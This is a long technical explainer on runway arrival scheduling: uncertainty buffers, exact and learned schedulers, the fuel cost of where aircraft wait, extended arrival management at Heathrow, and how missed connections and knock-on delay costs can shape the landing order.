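The gains depend heavily on the mix of aircraft. In the simulations, 40% or 45% of arrivals were heavy jets and 10% or 20% were small. If every arrival is a mid-sized jet, every gap is 69 seconds and no order is faster than any other. This may partly explain why Erzberger and Itoh saw so little improvement from two decades of such algorithms.

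### When the predictions are wrong

All the calculations so far treat the ETA as exact. Thipphavong and Mulfinger's *Design Considerations for a New Terminal Area Arrival Scheduler* cites an error of about 100 seconds in when aircraft reached their gates at Dallas/Fort Worth, even when controllers were working to a schedule. That is longer than most of the gaps in the four-aircraft example.

Errors are smaller near the runway. The same paper cites a spacing error of about 19 seconds between successive landings at Dallas/Fort Worth. If a model schedules two mid-sized jets exactly 69 seconds apart and the error is as likely to be early as late, the gap will come out too short half the time unless a controller steps in. The usual remedy is a buffer, meaning extra seconds on top of the minimum. For an unbroken queue of mid-sized jets and a bell-shaped error of 19 seconds, the trade looks like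 this:

| Buffer | Landings per hour | Chance that a given gap is too short |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 50% |
| 15 seconds | 43 | 21% |
| 30 seconds | 36 | 6% |

Buffers can slow traffic less than the table shows. Thipphavong and Mulfinger simulated Dallas/Fort Worth with four gates, four runways and more traffic than the airport handled at the time, running each setting 500 times. A 15-second buffer at the runway halved the number of aircraft that needed a controller to step in and added less than 10% to delay. In their simulation, though, the gates let aircraft through more slowly than the runways could land them, so the runways had time to spare. A 30-second buffer at the gates cut throughput by about 30%, compared with less than 10% for the same buffer at the runways. Thipphavong and Mulfinger advise keeping the gate buffer as small as possible and adjusting the runway buffer. At an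 airport where the runway is the bottleneck, the effect of a runway buffer would be closer to the table's.

A uniform buffer also wastes time on aircraft that arrive close to their predicted times. Chandran and Balakrishnan's *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Robust Runway Scheduling* extends position shifting to put the extra seconds where they help most. It defines a schedule's reliability as the probability that none of its gaps turns out too short. High reliability is hard to achieve because every gap has to be long enough. If each of the 19 gaps between 20 aircraft had an independent 95% chance of being long enough, all 19 would be long enough only 38% of the time. When a gap is too short, a controller has to step in before the aircraft get too close.

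For each sequence of aircraft and each pair of landing times, the program stores the highest achievable reliability. It produces a curve of reliability against throughput, and the airport can choose a point on that curve. The researchers assumed arrival-time errors of up to 300 seconds either way for ordinary aircraft, and up to 150 seconds for those with a flight management system, an onboard computer that helps the crew arrive on time.

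The example has 20 aircraft, due at 45 an hour. The baseline was first-come, first-served, with a buffer of 12 seconds between two equipped aircraft and 24 seconds otherwise. The program kept the same order and finished no later, but it widened the gap between the first two aircraft from 106 seconds to 160 and narrowed the gap between the eighth and ninth from 93 to 70. Overall, the schedule became substantially more reliable. Letting aircraft move one place in the order improved the trade-off further, and letting them move two places improved it again.

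The calculation takes less than a second for up to 50 aircraft with k = 1 or 2. It uses the simplifying assumption that the chance of a gap holding depends only on the gap just ahead. Chandran and Balakrishnan think this is reasonable if at least half the aircraft have the equipment.

### Faster exact solvers

Newer work aims to minimise total delay. The 2010 method could do this quickly only by leaving out time windows. Lin and Yang (2026), in *Real-time optimal delay minimization algorithms for aircraft on a same runway*, keep the time windows but drop the position limit.

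The algorithm adds aircraft one at a time, in order of scheduled time. It first tries the new aircraft in every slot without reordering the others, and records the lowest total delay. Then it looks for rearrangements that would reduce that delay further, concentrating on the two aircraft ahead of the new one and the two behind it. Rules about wake separation let it skip most of these rearrangements. For example, if every aircraft is late and certain other conditions hold, an order from lightest to heaviest is already optimal. In the four-aircraft example, this order is L1 L2 H1 H2.

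Lin and Yang tested their algorithm on 30 to 60 aircraft using one runway, with six wake categories and London Heathrow's landing gaps. They compared it with CPLEX, a commercial general-purpose solver, which they stopped after ten minutes. In one test with 60 landings, their algorithm took 2.69 seconds to find a schedule with an average delay of 16 minutes, compared with 19 minutes for the best CPLEX schedule. With 100 aircraft on two closely spaced runways, half landing and half taking off, the algorithm always finished within ten seconds.

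The speed is clear, but the claim that the schedules are optimal depends on 13 assumptions about how the gaps relate to one another and how the aircraft follow one another in the sequence. An airport with different gaps would have to check that these assumptions still hold. Lin and Yang also leave out the detailed proofs of three of their theorems. Beating a solver that ran out of time is good evidence of a better schedule, but it doesn't prove that the schedule is optimal.

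The tests were also extreme, with 60 aircraft due within 30 minutes, more than twice what one runway can land in that time. They set no limit on how many positions an aircraft could move in the queue, so only the time window, at least an hour long, stopped the algorithm from sending an aircraft to the back.

### Schedulers that learn

A learned scheduler does most of its computing in advance. Maru (2025), in *A Graph-Enhanced Deep-Reinforcement Learning Framework for the Aircraft Landing Problem*, trained a neural network by having it generate schedules, scoring each one and adjusting the network to raise the scores. The score combined delay cost, separation, throughput and smooth spacing. The network represents each aircraft as a point linked to all the others, so the landing time it generates for one depends on the rest. Training on groups of 5 to 30 aircraft took about 40 hours.

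The network's output may break the separation rules, so ordinary code checks it. The code takes the aircraft in order of priority score and compares each proposed time with those it has already assigned. If a gap is too short, it adjusts the proposed time and tries again, backtracking after seven failed retries.

Maru tested the system on traffic recorded at Paris-Orly:

| Method | Landings per hour | Average cost | Average computing time |
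|---|---|---|---|
| Learned scheduler | 47 | 1,478 | 1.81 seconds |
| General-purpose solver | 49 | 1,416 | over an hour |
| Tabu search (a trial-and-error method) | 43 | 1,593 | 40.7 seconds |
| FCFS | 34 | 1,770 | 0.1 seconds or less |

The system solved the test cases with 30 to 50 aircraft in under a second, as stated in the abstract, but it took four to six seconds on the two longest files.

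The throughput figures are harder to accept. Maru's separation table requires 69 seconds between two medium jets, which allows about 52 landings an hour on one runway, yet the learned scheduler lands 57 and 58 an hour in two of the test cases. The improvement over FCFS is 38%, compared with about 5% in the Denver simulations. Different traffic might explain some of that, but a weak FCFS baseline or an unusual way of measuring throughput seems more likely. The comparison between the learned scheduler and the general-purpose solver is probably more reliable, since both were measured the same way.

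A learned policy is much faster than a general-purpose solver, but specialised exact methods are fast too. Position shifting with k = 2 orders 50 aircraft in about a hundredth of a second, and the result is provably the best order within that limit. Learning is more useful when the delay penalties are complicated, because exact methods then slow down. At Orly, for example, the penalty for each further minute depends on how late the aircraft already is.

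The landing orders from Maru's scheduler had objective values within about 4% of the solver's on average, but there is no limit on how much worse than the best order its result could be on a new day. The solver's results are themselves an uncertain benchmark, because Maru had to simplify the problem to get them. The scheduler relies entirely on the checking code to keep aircraft separated. If it fails to find a permitted order, one may still exist, whereas the dynamic programme can determine whether one does.

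Other researchers have asked language models to write the search method itself. *Beyond Algorithm Evolution* (2025) tried this on the single-runway problem and reports that established frameworks failed when they used GPT-4o-mini. That model was small and already old by then, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could do.

### Reshuffling, stale predictions and orders nobody can fly

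A solver that finds the best order at every update can still be hard to work with, because small changes in ETA can make it reverse earlier decisions. In the four-aircraft example with k = 1, the best order, L1 H1 L2 H2, finishes at 277 seconds, and H1 L1 L2 H2 finishes at 286. If L1's ETA slips by ten seconds, the first order finishes at 287, so the second is now better by one second. A solver that starts from scratch at each update then swaps H1 and L1, which moves L1's landing time from 10 seconds to 157. If the ETA returns to its original value at the next update, the solver swaps them back.

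The freeze described earlier stops the order from changing for aircraft close to landing. For those further out, a designer can require a new order to save at least a set amount of time, say 30 seconds, before it replaces the old one. Maru mentions another remedy, which Beasley and colleagues proposed in 2004. They added constraints that limit how much a new schedule can differ from the previous one, although this makes the problem larger.

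Keeping an old landing order can cause delays when the predictions behind it are out of date. Suppose the model has fixed the order L1 L2 H1 H2, and L2 then turns out to be 200 seconds late. The runway stands empty between L1 and L2, H1 waits 260 seconds, and the last aircraft lands at 356 seconds. If L2's delay had been predicted, the model could have chosen L1 H1 L2 H2, and the last aircraft would have landed at 277 seconds. An error of this size is well within the range that Chandran and Balakrishnan assumed for aircraft without a flight management system.

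The third failure is an order that satisfies every constraint in the model but that no controller could carry out. If H1 and L2 are on the same route with H1 ahead, the order L1 L2 H1 H2 requires L2 to overtake a heavy jet. Ruling out overtaking moves the earliest possible finish from 225 seconds back to 277. Balakrishnan and Chandran report that the arrival managers then in use at Frankfurt, Paris and Dallas/Fort Worth allowed very little overtaking. These systems used versions of position shifting, with rules of thumb for overtaking and time windows.

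Delaying an aircraft can be just as impractical. According to Thipphavong and Mulfinger's figures, an aircraft can absorb about 70 to 90 seconds of delay at Dallas/Fort Worth by slowing down between the gate and the runway. H1's 129-second wait exceeds that, so if H1 had already passed the gate when the model set the order, controllers would have to send it on a longer path.

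## Fuel burn and the choice of where an aircraft waits

In the four-aircraft example, sending the heavy jet H1 on a longer path to lose 129 seconds would burn roughly 240 kg of fuel. If H1 lost the same 129 seconds by slowing down in the cruise, it might burn no extra fuel. A sequencing model that counts fuel therefore has to include where each aircraft waits as well as how long.

### From minutes to kilograms

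When an aircraft waits by flying further, the calculation is simple:

extra fuel = minutes of delay × fuel burned per minute

The burn rate depends mainly on the type of aircraft. *Analysis of Delay Reducing and Fuel Saving Sequencing and Spacing Algorithms* (Neuman and Erzberger, 1991) gives cruise figures for one jet in the "large" class, which includes most single-aisle airliners, and puts heavy jets, the wide-body class, at about double. *En Route Speed Control Methods for Transferring Terminal Delay* (Jones, Lovell and Ball, 2013) uses EUROCONTROL's aircraft performance database to calculate an average for arrivals at Atlanta. Airways' *How we calculate aircraft emissions in New Zealand controlled airspace* gives a much lower rate for turboprops. The table also includes the rate implied by Ryanair's reserve fuel figures.

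| Aircraft | Phase of flight | Fuel per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow-body jet | Cruise, 27,000 to 37,000 feet | 52–61 kg |
| Wide-body jet | Cruise | about 105–120 kg |
| Average Atlanta arrival | 10,000 to 25,000 feet, 220 to 300 knots | 47–62 kg |
| Boeing 737 | Final reserve | 37 kg |
| Turboprop | Average | 13 kg |

The cruise figures are from 1991, and newer jets burn less. The examples below use 50 kg a minute as a round number for a narrow-body.

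Fuel burn also depends on height and speed. At 72% of the speed of sound, the jet in Neuman and Erzberger's analysis burned 59 kg a minute at 27,000 feet and 53 kg at 32,000 feet. Speeding up to 80% at 32,000 feet raised the rate to 61 kg a minute.

Slowing down needs a different sum:

extra fuel = fuel for the slower flight − fuel for the planned flight

A slower jet flies for longer but burns less fuel each minute, and within limits the two effects nearly cancel out. Jones and colleagues call delaying a flight by slowing it down "nearly costless". It can even save fuel: in one example from Neuman and Erzberger, a jet 250 nautical miles from Denver could slow down to arrive two minutes later and burn 36 kg less. Airlines don't normally plan to fly that slowly, because crews and maintenance cost money by the hour.

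### Four places to wait

The table compares a five-minute wait for a typical jet. The upper holding figure comes from a forecast by the SESAR Joint Undertaking, which runs Europe's air traffic research programme. It expected that avoiding 26,000 minutes of low-level holding a year at London Gatwick would save 1,200 tonnes of fuel, or 46 kg a minute.

| Where the aircraft waits | Extra fuel | Main drawback |
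|---|---|---|
| At the gate | almost none | Depends on the earliest, least certain forecast |
| In the cruise, by slowing down | about none | Loses only a few minutes |
| On a longer path near the airport | 235–310 kg | Takes up airspace and controllers' attention |
| In a holding pattern | 185–230 kg | Takes up airspace and controllers' attention |

The last two ranges assume different aircraft and speeds, so they don't show that holding burns less fuel than a longer path. Holding and a longer path both add miles, usually at low altitude, where aircraft burn more fuel per mile.

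An aircraft can absorb a delay by slowing down only if it has enough distance left to fly. A jet covers 350 nautical miles in about 47 minutes at 450 knots. Flying 5% slower adds two and a half minutes. Adding ten minutes would mean flying 18% slower, which is too slow for many jets at cruising height, so most of a ten-minute wait has to happen somewhere else.

Longer paths also vary in how much fuel they use. In a layout called point merge, aircraft fly along an arc at a constant distance from a single point and turn towards it when there is room. De Wilde (2018) simulated this layout in *Implementing point merge system based arrival management at Amsterdam Airport Schiphol* and found that flights used 14% to 33% less fuel than in the existing operation, where controllers steer each aircraft by radar. The aircraft waited higher up and then descended without levelling off, so some of the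 saving comes from the smoother descent.

### Why some of the queue stays in the air

If forecasts were perfect, every aircraft would wait at the gate. But holding a three-hour flight on the ground requires predicting the queue more than three hours ahead. The prediction improves as the aircraft approaches its destination, when it can no longer wait at the gate.

Time lost by waiting too long on the ground is also hard to recover. The jet that Neuman and Erzberger studied could usually make up less than two and a half minutes by flying faster over the last 250 nautical miles.

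Suppose a narrow-body waits five minutes too long at its gate and the runway stands empty for the 69 seconds in which it could have landed. It must then land during the rush that follows, and if 20 aircraft are behind it in an unbroken queue, each of them lands 69 seconds later. That adds 23 minutes of flying in total, which burns about 1,150 kg of fuel. The five minutes at the gate saved at most 250 kg, so a 22% chance of this delay would cancel the expected saving.

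A sensible plan splits the wait. If the forecast delay is 12 minutes but the actual delay could be anywhere from 5 to 20, the flight can spend about five minutes at the gate, lose a few more in the cruise once the forecast is firmer, and take the rest near the airport. Short flights can do more of their waiting on the ground because they leave closer to their landing time, when the landing queue is easier to predict.

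Some airports deliberately keep aircraft queuing in the air. NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, says in *Trial to cut Heathrow holding times enters full operational service* that Heathrow's schedule fills 98% of its capacity and that the airport relies on the steady supply of aircraft from its holding stacks. When one aircraft is late, another is close enough to take its place.

Aircraft burn a lot of fuel while they wait to land. NATS's *Heathrow holding times on the decline thanks to new technology* reports that about 10,000 flights a month use the holds, for an average of just over 7.5 minutes. At 50 kg a minute, they would burn about 3,750 tonnes of fuel a month, and the real figure is probably higher because many Heathrow arrivals are wide-bodies. Some of this waiting is needed to keep the runway full, but the NATS figures don't show how much shorter the queue could be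 before landing slots went unused.

### Speeding up the first aircraft

A model can also shorten a queue by making its first aircraft land early. Neuman and Erzberger call this time advance.

In the first section's example, aircraft A landed on time, B was delayed 49 seconds and C was delayed 78. If A speeds up and lands 49 seconds early, B has no delay and C's falls to 29 seconds. A burns an extra 38 kg of fuel at 46 kg for each minute gained, a rate typical of Neuman and Erzberger's figures. B and C together avoid 98 seconds of waiting, which saves 82 kg at 50 kg a minute. If only B were behind it, A would burn 38 kg to save 41 kg, so speeding up would hardly be worthwhile.

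The saving also depends on where B and C would have waited. If they would have absorbed the delay by slowing down in the cruise, the extra 38 kg of fuel A burns lets them land earlier but saves almost no fuel.

Neuman and Erzberger's method has three steps:

1. Put the aircraft in first-come, first-served order and calculate their landing times.
2. Make every landing time earlier by the same amount, up to two minutes.
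3. Work back from the last aircraft and cancel any advance that does not help the aircraft behind.

They chose the size of the advance in step 2 by simulating traffic with a simple formula that weighed extra fuel against delay. The penalty for landing one minute early equaled the benefit of avoiding one minute of delay. The penalty for landing two minutes early was four times as large, because fuel use climbs steeply near an aircraft's top speed. The best advance grew with traffic, and they recommended no advance below 20 arrivals an hour and the full amount above 40. The formula used the same penalties for heavy and large jets to avoid favoring any aircraft.

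In simulations of Denver with 40 arrivals an hour and 30% heavy jets, advancing arrivals by up to one minute cut the average delay from 5.03 minutes to 4.25. Also letting aircraft move one place in the landing order cut it to 3.88. Time advance moves a whole queue earlier but leaves the gaps between aircraft unchanged, so the landing rate hardly rises. Reordering shortens the gaps, and in heavier traffic it added about 0.75 landings an hour, or 2%.

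### Fuel against throughput

Lee's MIT thesis, *Tradeoff Evaluation of Scheduling Algorithms for Terminal-Area Air Traffic Control* (2008), combined time advance with position shifting. Lee used published arrival times for one runway at Dallas/Fort Worth, fuel costs reported by airlines, and Neuman and Erzberger's figures for the cost of speeding up. The table shows the extra fuel cost in three of the six hours studied, compared with every aircraft landing at its ETA.

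| Hour | Aircraft | FCFS | FCFS, up to 3 minutes early | One place moved, none early | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 am | 35 | $1,113 | $306 | $924 | $236 |
| 12–1 pm | 41 | $2,585 | $1,140 | $2,112 | $866 |
| 1–2 pm | 41 | $7,208 | $6,978 | $6,099 | $5,870 |

In the first two hours, speeding aircraft up saved far more than reordering them. Between 1 and 2 pm, speeding them up saved very little, although there were as many aircraft as in the hour before. Lee attributes this to more aircraft following one another on the same routes, where they could not overtake. In the three lightest hours, allowing more than about three minutes of advance saved almost nothing further.

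Lee also measured how much optimizing for either fuel cost or throughput worsens the other. The schedule with the lowest fuel cost reduced throughput by 1.7% on average and 8% at worst. The schedule with the highest throughput raised the extra fuel cost by 1.4% on average and 20% at worst. All of these are percentages of the first-come, first-served figures. Either goal would do on an average day, but the worst cases are a good reason to calculate both schedules before picking one.

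In one of Lee's simulated rushes, with 30 aircraft that could each move up to three places in the landing order, the schedule with the earliest last landing finished 15 seconds sooner than the one with the lowest average delay. However, its aircraft waited 14 minutes longer in total, which would burn about 700 kg more fuel if they all waited near the airport. Finishing sooner is worth the extra delay and fuel only if more aircraft are waiting to use the runway.

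These results assume that every aircraft can land exactly at the time the model assigns. They also measure fuel in dollars instead of kilograms, which can let airline finances affect the landing order. Two airlines in Lee's data flew the same type of regional jet, but one reported fuel costs 2.7 times the other's, partly because it paid a different price. A model using those figures would put more weight on avoiding delays for the airline with the more expensive fuel.

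Other studies find the same conflict. In de Wilde's Schiphol simulation, letting aircraft move up to two places saved as much as 4.74% of fuel compared with first-come, first-served order, but the last aircraft landed slightly later. Toratani, Wickramasinghe and Itoh, in *Study on the Arrival Manager*, simulated 37 arrivals at Tokyo's Haneda airport and minimised this for each aircraft:

fuel burned + w × flight time

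Raising the weight w from 1 to 4 made every aircraft arrive earlier and increased the total fuel burned. The runways benefited less than the earlier arrivals suggest, because the model moved fewer aircraft from the busier runway to the quieter one. Low total flight time was therefore a poor indicator of runway capacity.

### Automated arrivals at Newark

*Validation of an Automated System for Arrival Traffic Management*, a 2022 NASA study by Windhorst, Lauderdale and colleagues, compared how software and human controllers handled the same 54 flights. The controllers had actually landed these flights at Newark on one clear morning in September 2019. In the simulation, the software took over each flight 250 nautical miles out and steered it to the final approach, while other aircraft in the area followed their recorded tracks.

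| Average per flight | Controllers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 39 min 30 s | 41 min 45 s |
| Distance | 241 nautical miles | 255 nautical miles |
| Fuel | 2,960 lb (1,343 kg) | 2,615 lb (1,186 kg) |

The flights scheduled by the software took longer and went further than those handled by controllers, but burned 346 lb (157 kg) less fuel. Controllers had mostly left flights on their normal routes until they were near the airport, then used wide turns to space them out. The software delayed flights earlier, at cruising height, by slowing them down or giving them a longer path. Those flights started their descent later and flew more directly near the airport.

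The average saving of 346 lb is probably close to a best case. The software had perfect predictions of where every aircraft would go, which no real system has. Windhorst and colleagues did not check in detail whether it always kept aircraft far enough apart, and fixing any violations could reduce the saving. The software also levelled flights off at different heights from those in the real procedures, which exist partly to keep Newark's arrivals clear of other traffic. One heavy jet accounted for 2,398 lb of the total saving, and without it the average drops to about 307 lb.

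The software's landing rate also peaked lower, at four aircraft in five minutes against the controllers' five. The software delayed two flights too much, and the researchers had not worked out why. An earlier NASA study of Denver arrivals, a simulation with human participants, found smaller fuel savings of 65 lb in medium traffic and 170 lb in heavy traffic.

### Slowing aircraft before they reach the queue

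Extended arrival management reduces the fuel burned in waiting by slowing aircraft down well before they reach the airport. Heathrow's version, XMAN, began in April 2014. When delays build up over London, controllers in neighbouring countries slow aircraft down as much as 350 miles away. Before this, NATS could influence an arrival only after it entered UK airspace, which can be just 80 miles from the airport.

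The trial aimed to cut average holding time, then just under eight minutes, by at least a quarter, or about two minutes, according to NATS's *Trial aims to cut Heathrow holding times*. In December 2015, Avionics Today (2015) reported that the trial had become permanent. By then, NATS had recorded a cut of up to one minute for the flights affected, and it put the annual saving at 8,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and £1.65 million of fuel.

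That is roughly 2,500 tonnes of fuel a year, or about 21 kg for each flight that used the holds. The amount per flight is much less than the 157 kg in the Newark simulation, but it comes from a working system that changed only the flights' speed, and only when delays were building.

NATS also reported that average holding for all flights had fallen from about 8.5 minutes in early 2014 to just over 7.5. Both XMAN and the time-based wake separation that Heathrow introduced in March 2015 contributed to this drop, and the published figures do not separate their effects. NATS puts the saving at more than 3,000 hours of holding a year, although one minute for each of 10,000 flights a month comes to only 2,000 hours. These figures are before-and-after comparisons by the company that runs the system, so differences in weather or traffic may explain part of the change. They are also more than a decade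 old.

Jones and colleagues cite United Airlines trials on flights into Heathrow, where controlling speed in the cruise also saved an average of 45 kg of fuel per flight. At Sydney, a tool that let pilots adjust their speed up to 1,000 nautical miles from the airport saved an estimated 1,000 tonnes of fuel in 2008.

Jones and colleagues tested the idea for Atlanta with four hours of traffic from May 2012. Their model gave each flight a target time when it was about 500 nautical miles away. This moved 58% of the delay, or 1.69 minutes per flight, from the airport area to the cruise, and they estimated that it saved 86 kg of fuel per flight. They calculated the saving by multiplying the minutes moved by a fuel burn rate, assuming that slowing down burned no extra fuel.

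More than half of the flights had taken off less than 500 nautical miles from Atlanta, so the model could not slow them down, and they took landing slots it had planned for others. Crews also have to follow the target times. When only 40% of the managed flights complied, the model still moved a third of the delay away from the airport. At 30% compliance, delay near the airport was worse than with no target times. The exact threshold is uncertain because the results were so noisy that 70% compliance did better than 90%.

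## Missed connections and delay passed on to later flights

Each extra minute in a holding pattern burns about the same amount of fuel, but the cost of missed connections can jump from one minute to the next. If a group of passengers has 15 minutes to spare, the first 15 minutes of delay add almost nothing to that cost, while the sixteenth can leave the airline paying for a new booking, a meal and a hotel room for each of them.

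### Costs that rise in steps

Airlines sell a connection only if the gap between the two flights is at least the airport's minimum connecting time. *Dynamic Airline Centric Inbound Priority Sequencing* (Hoogendoorn, 2022), a Delft University of Technology thesis, uses 50 minutes for every connection at Amsterdam Schiphol. A passenger due at the gate at 10:00 with an onward flight at 11:05 therefore has 15 minutes of slack.

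The earlier sections measured delay against the estimated time of arrival (ETA), but whether passengers make their connections depends on how late the flight is against the timetable. An aircraft running ten minutes early can wait ten minutes without putting anyone's connection at risk.

For one flight, the cost is a sum over its groups of connecting passengers:

connection cost = Σ n(g) × c(g) × m(g)

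Here n(g) is the number of passengers in group g and c(g) is the cost of one missed connection. The last term, m(g), is 1 if the flight is later than the group's slack and 0 if it is not. Suppose a flight carries three groups:

| Onward flight | Passengers | Slack | Cost each | Cost if missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly service | 8 | 6 minutes | €150 | €1,200 |
| Last flight of the day | 20 | 15 minutes | €450 | €9,000 |
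| Twice-daily service | 5 | 40 minutes | €300 | €1,500 |

Missed connections cost nothing if the flight is five minutes late, €1,200 if it is 14 minutes late and €10,200 if it is 16 minutes late. The cost then stays the same until minute 40. Aircraft B in the first section had to lose 49 seconds. The same delay to this flight would usually add nothing to the cost, but it would add €9,000 if it took the flight past the 15-minute mark.

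Because arrival predictions are uncertain, the expected cost of delay rises gradually rather than in steps. If the prediction has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of three minutes, a flight predicted to be 14 minutes late has a 37% chance of being more than 15 minutes late. The expected cost for the group of 20 is then about €3,300. Landing the flight two minutes sooner cuts that to about €1,400, but a model that treated the prediction as exact would show no benefit. A careful designer would therefore multiply the cost of each group's missed connection by the probability of missing it.

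Compensation law can also make a few more minutes of delay expensive. Under the European Union rules in force in October 2025, passengers who arrived at least three hours late could generally claim €250 or more each, unless extraordinary circumstances had caused the delay. If a flight carrying 150 passengers is already 2 hours 55 minutes late, another ten minutes could cost the airline €37,500. That month, airlines asked for higher delay thresholds in ERA's *Revision of Regulation 261 / 2004* (2025), a joint industry position, arguing that this would encourage them to operate a flight late instead of cancelling it.

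The law also limits how long crews may be on duty. If a crew is due to finish its last flight of the day 20 minutes before reaching that limit, it can still fly after a 15-minute delay, but a 25-minute delay may mean the airline has to find another crew.

### How one late arrival delays other flights

Reactionary delay is delay to a later flight caused by the late arrival of its aircraft, crew or passengers. The aircraft is the simplest case, because airlines usually plan a little more time on the ground than the crew needs to unload, clean and reload. That slack absorbs some of the delay at each stop:

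next flight's delay = the larger of (this flight's delay − slack) and zero

With ten minutes of slack at every turnaround, one aircraft's day could go like this:

| Flight | After a 30-minute delay | After a 12-minute delay |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 12 |
| Second | 20 | 2 |
| Third | 10 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 14 |

The 30-minute delay is two and a half times the 12-minute one but causes more than four times as much delay over the day. Starting one minute later adds four minutes in total to the 30-minute case, where the delays become 31, 21, 11 and 1 minutes, but only two to the 12-minute case, where they become 13 and 3.

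The same 30-minute delay on the aircraft's last flight would total only 30 minutes, because the aircraft then stands idle overnight. A minute saved in the morning is therefore usually worth more than one saved in the evening. There are exceptions, since passengers who miss the last connection of the day need a hotel and some airports close at night.

A late arrival at a hub, an airport where an airline's passengers change flights, can delay several departures at once. Suppose the aircraft is due to continue to Oslo, its pilots are due to fly a different aircraft to Rome, and 12 of its passengers are booked to Boston. If the airline waits for all of them, three flights leave late, and each can delay others. Hub airlines also schedule their arrivals and departures in waves to keep connections short, so the runway is busiest when the schedule has the least spare time.

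*European airline delay cost reference values* (Cook and Tanner, 2015), a University of Westminster report that uses EUROCONTROL's records of delay and its causes, reports that reactionary delay made up about 44% of all delay minutes in Europe in 2014. Each minute of original delay led to another 0.8 minutes of reactionary delay, which is 44% of the combined 1.8 minutes. The ratio had been the same around 2009 and 2010. About 86% of reactionary delay reached the next flight through the aircraft itself, and the rest came through crews, passengers and other links. The split varied a good deal between airlines.

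### What a minute of delay costs

Cook and Tanner estimated what delay costs airlines for 15 types of aircraft. They added up the costs of fuel, maintenance, crew, passengers and the reactionary delay that follows. Passenger costs include "hard" ones, such as rebooking, meals and compensation, and "soft" ones, mainly business lost when people switch to a more punctual airline. The table gives their central estimates for an Airbus A320, a common single-aisle jet, delayed while waiting to land. The last column gives their network-wide average for original and reactionary delay together.

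| Delay | Total cost | Cost per minute | Total delay per minute of original delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | €250 | €50 | 1.5 minutes |
| 15 minutes | €1,000 | €67 | 1.7 minutes |
| 30 minutes | €2,820 | €94 | 2.0 minutes |
| 60 minutes | €10,370 | €173 | 2.5 minutes |
| 120 minutes | €47,270 | €394 | 3.6 minutes |

The costs rise smoothly because they are averages over many flights, whose individual costs jump at different times. No single flight follows the curve. It is a reasonable substitute when only the aircraft type and the length of the delay are known, but it would put the cost of the 49 seconds in the earlier example at around €50 or €100. The true cost would usually be zero but could be as much as €9,000.

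People often quote a single figure from the same report, €100 a minute. This is a European average for flights that flow managers had delayed, and Cook and Tanner advise "considerable caution" in using it. For the A320 waiting to land, it gives twice the table's cost for a five-minute delay and about 40% less than the table's cost for an hour. A sequencing model that used it for every minute would assign the same cost to delaying twelve flights by five minutes each as to delaying one flight by an hour. In the table, the twelve short delays cost €3,000 in total and the long one costs €10,370.

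The estimates are rough. For a 60-minute delay, the low and high scenarios are €4,850 and €18,970. Passenger costs are often the largest part of the total and are the least certain. The researchers asked more than 400 airlines and other airspace users for evidence but received little, and for 2014 they mostly raised their older passenger figures in line with inflation. One major European carrier's own costs for a one-hour delay were within 5% of theirs for single-aisle jets and within 20% for wide-bodies. That is encouraging, but it is only one airline. The prices are also more than a decade old. CORDIS's *Behavioural Economics for ATM Concepts*, the EU's page for a research project called BEACON, lists a later update to the calculation.

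### Putting connections into the landing order

An earlier Delft thesis tested how much an airline could gain by changing the speed of its own flights before they joined the landing queue. Vervaat (2020), in *Airline based priority flight sequencing of aircraft arriving at an airport*, used KLM's flights into Schiphol. KLM operates about half the arrivals there, and many of its passengers are changing planes. The model works as follows:

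1. Two hours before landing, it takes each flight's ETA.
2. It considers flying KLM's aircraft up to 5% or 10 knots faster or slower, whichever is larger. That can gain just over four minutes or lose almost five. Other airlines' flights keep their speed.
3. It simulates what controllers would do from 28 minutes before landing, when they take the aircraft first come, first served.
4. It adds up KLM's costs for fuel, missed connections and lost future business, and picks the set of speeds with the lowest total.

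Controllers therefore keep their usual rule, and the airline changes the order in which its flights reach them. Three KLM flights from 25 January 2019 show how this works:

| Flight | Timetable | Landing without the model | Landing with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLM1182 | 12:45 | 12:30:43 | 12:32:18 |
| KLM86N | 12:35 | 12:32:07 | 12:33:42 |
| KLM1870 | 12:15 | 12:33:31 | 12:30:54 |

KLM1870 was late, and the two flights ahead of it were early. By speeding it up and slowing the others down, the model saved five connections and €1,351. The other two flights landed 95 seconds later but were still ahead of the timetable, and each also became slightly cheaper to operate. (The thesis gives KLM1870's gain as 213 seconds, but its listed landing times are only 157 seconds apart.)

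Over the day, with 573 arrivals, missed connections fell from 436 to 362 and KLM's delay costs fell by 21%. One flight from Moscow was more than four hours late, and 98% of its connecting passengers missed their onward flights with or without the model. Landing it two and a half minutes sooner saved only about €50. A rule that always favoured the most delayed aircraft would have given this flight an early place in the queue for little benefit.

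The model changed the speed of 285 flights, nearly all of KLM's arrivals that day. When Vervaat added a €50 penalty for each instruction, the number dropped to 91 and the number of passengers who missed a connection did not rise, so roughly two-thirds of the instructions had not helped passengers make their connections. The total cost rose by about 4%, mostly because of fuel.

KLM kept its passenger flow data confidential, so Vervaat drew each passenger's slack at random from a distribution averaging 45 minutes. The 74 passengers saved from missing a connection are therefore simulated. The model also had every arrival time in advance.

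Two years later, Hoogendoorn worked with KLM to remove that second simplification. The resulting model recalculates whenever a new flight comes within range or an onward flight's departure time changes. If the flight to Boston is going to leave 30 minutes late, the passengers connecting to it no longer need to hurry, and their incoming aircraft can slow down. To keep the plan stable, the model applies a small penalty for changing a target time already issued. More than 90% of recalculations left a flight's target unchanged.

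In a simulation of 18 summer mornings in 2022, covering 843 flights from the west, a model that could speed up or slow down flights cut missed connections from 1,102 to 698. On the five busiest mornings, they fell by more than half. KLM's total costs fell by 12%, and half of that saving was fuel. On four of the mornings, missed connections rose from 146 to 227 when the model could only slow flights down.

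Part of the improvement comes from an unrealistic baseline. The simulator could separate two aircraft that were too close only by sending one around a full four-minute hold. On 21 June, flight KL0646 flew two of these holds and passed the start of its approach at 05:52:41. With the model it passed at 05:45:16, more than seven minutes sooner. Hoogendoorn acknowledges that real controllers would probably have spaced the aircraft by turning or slowing them. At the simulation's minimum gap of 139 seconds, KL0646 would have passed at about 05:47:16 in the original order, so the model's advantage was closer to two minutes.

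The two theses also assign different costs to a missed connection at the same airline, €139 in 2020 and €450 in 2022. In both, changing the figure by 10% had almost no effect. A threefold difference could matter more, because it changes how much fuel is worth burning to save one passenger's connection.

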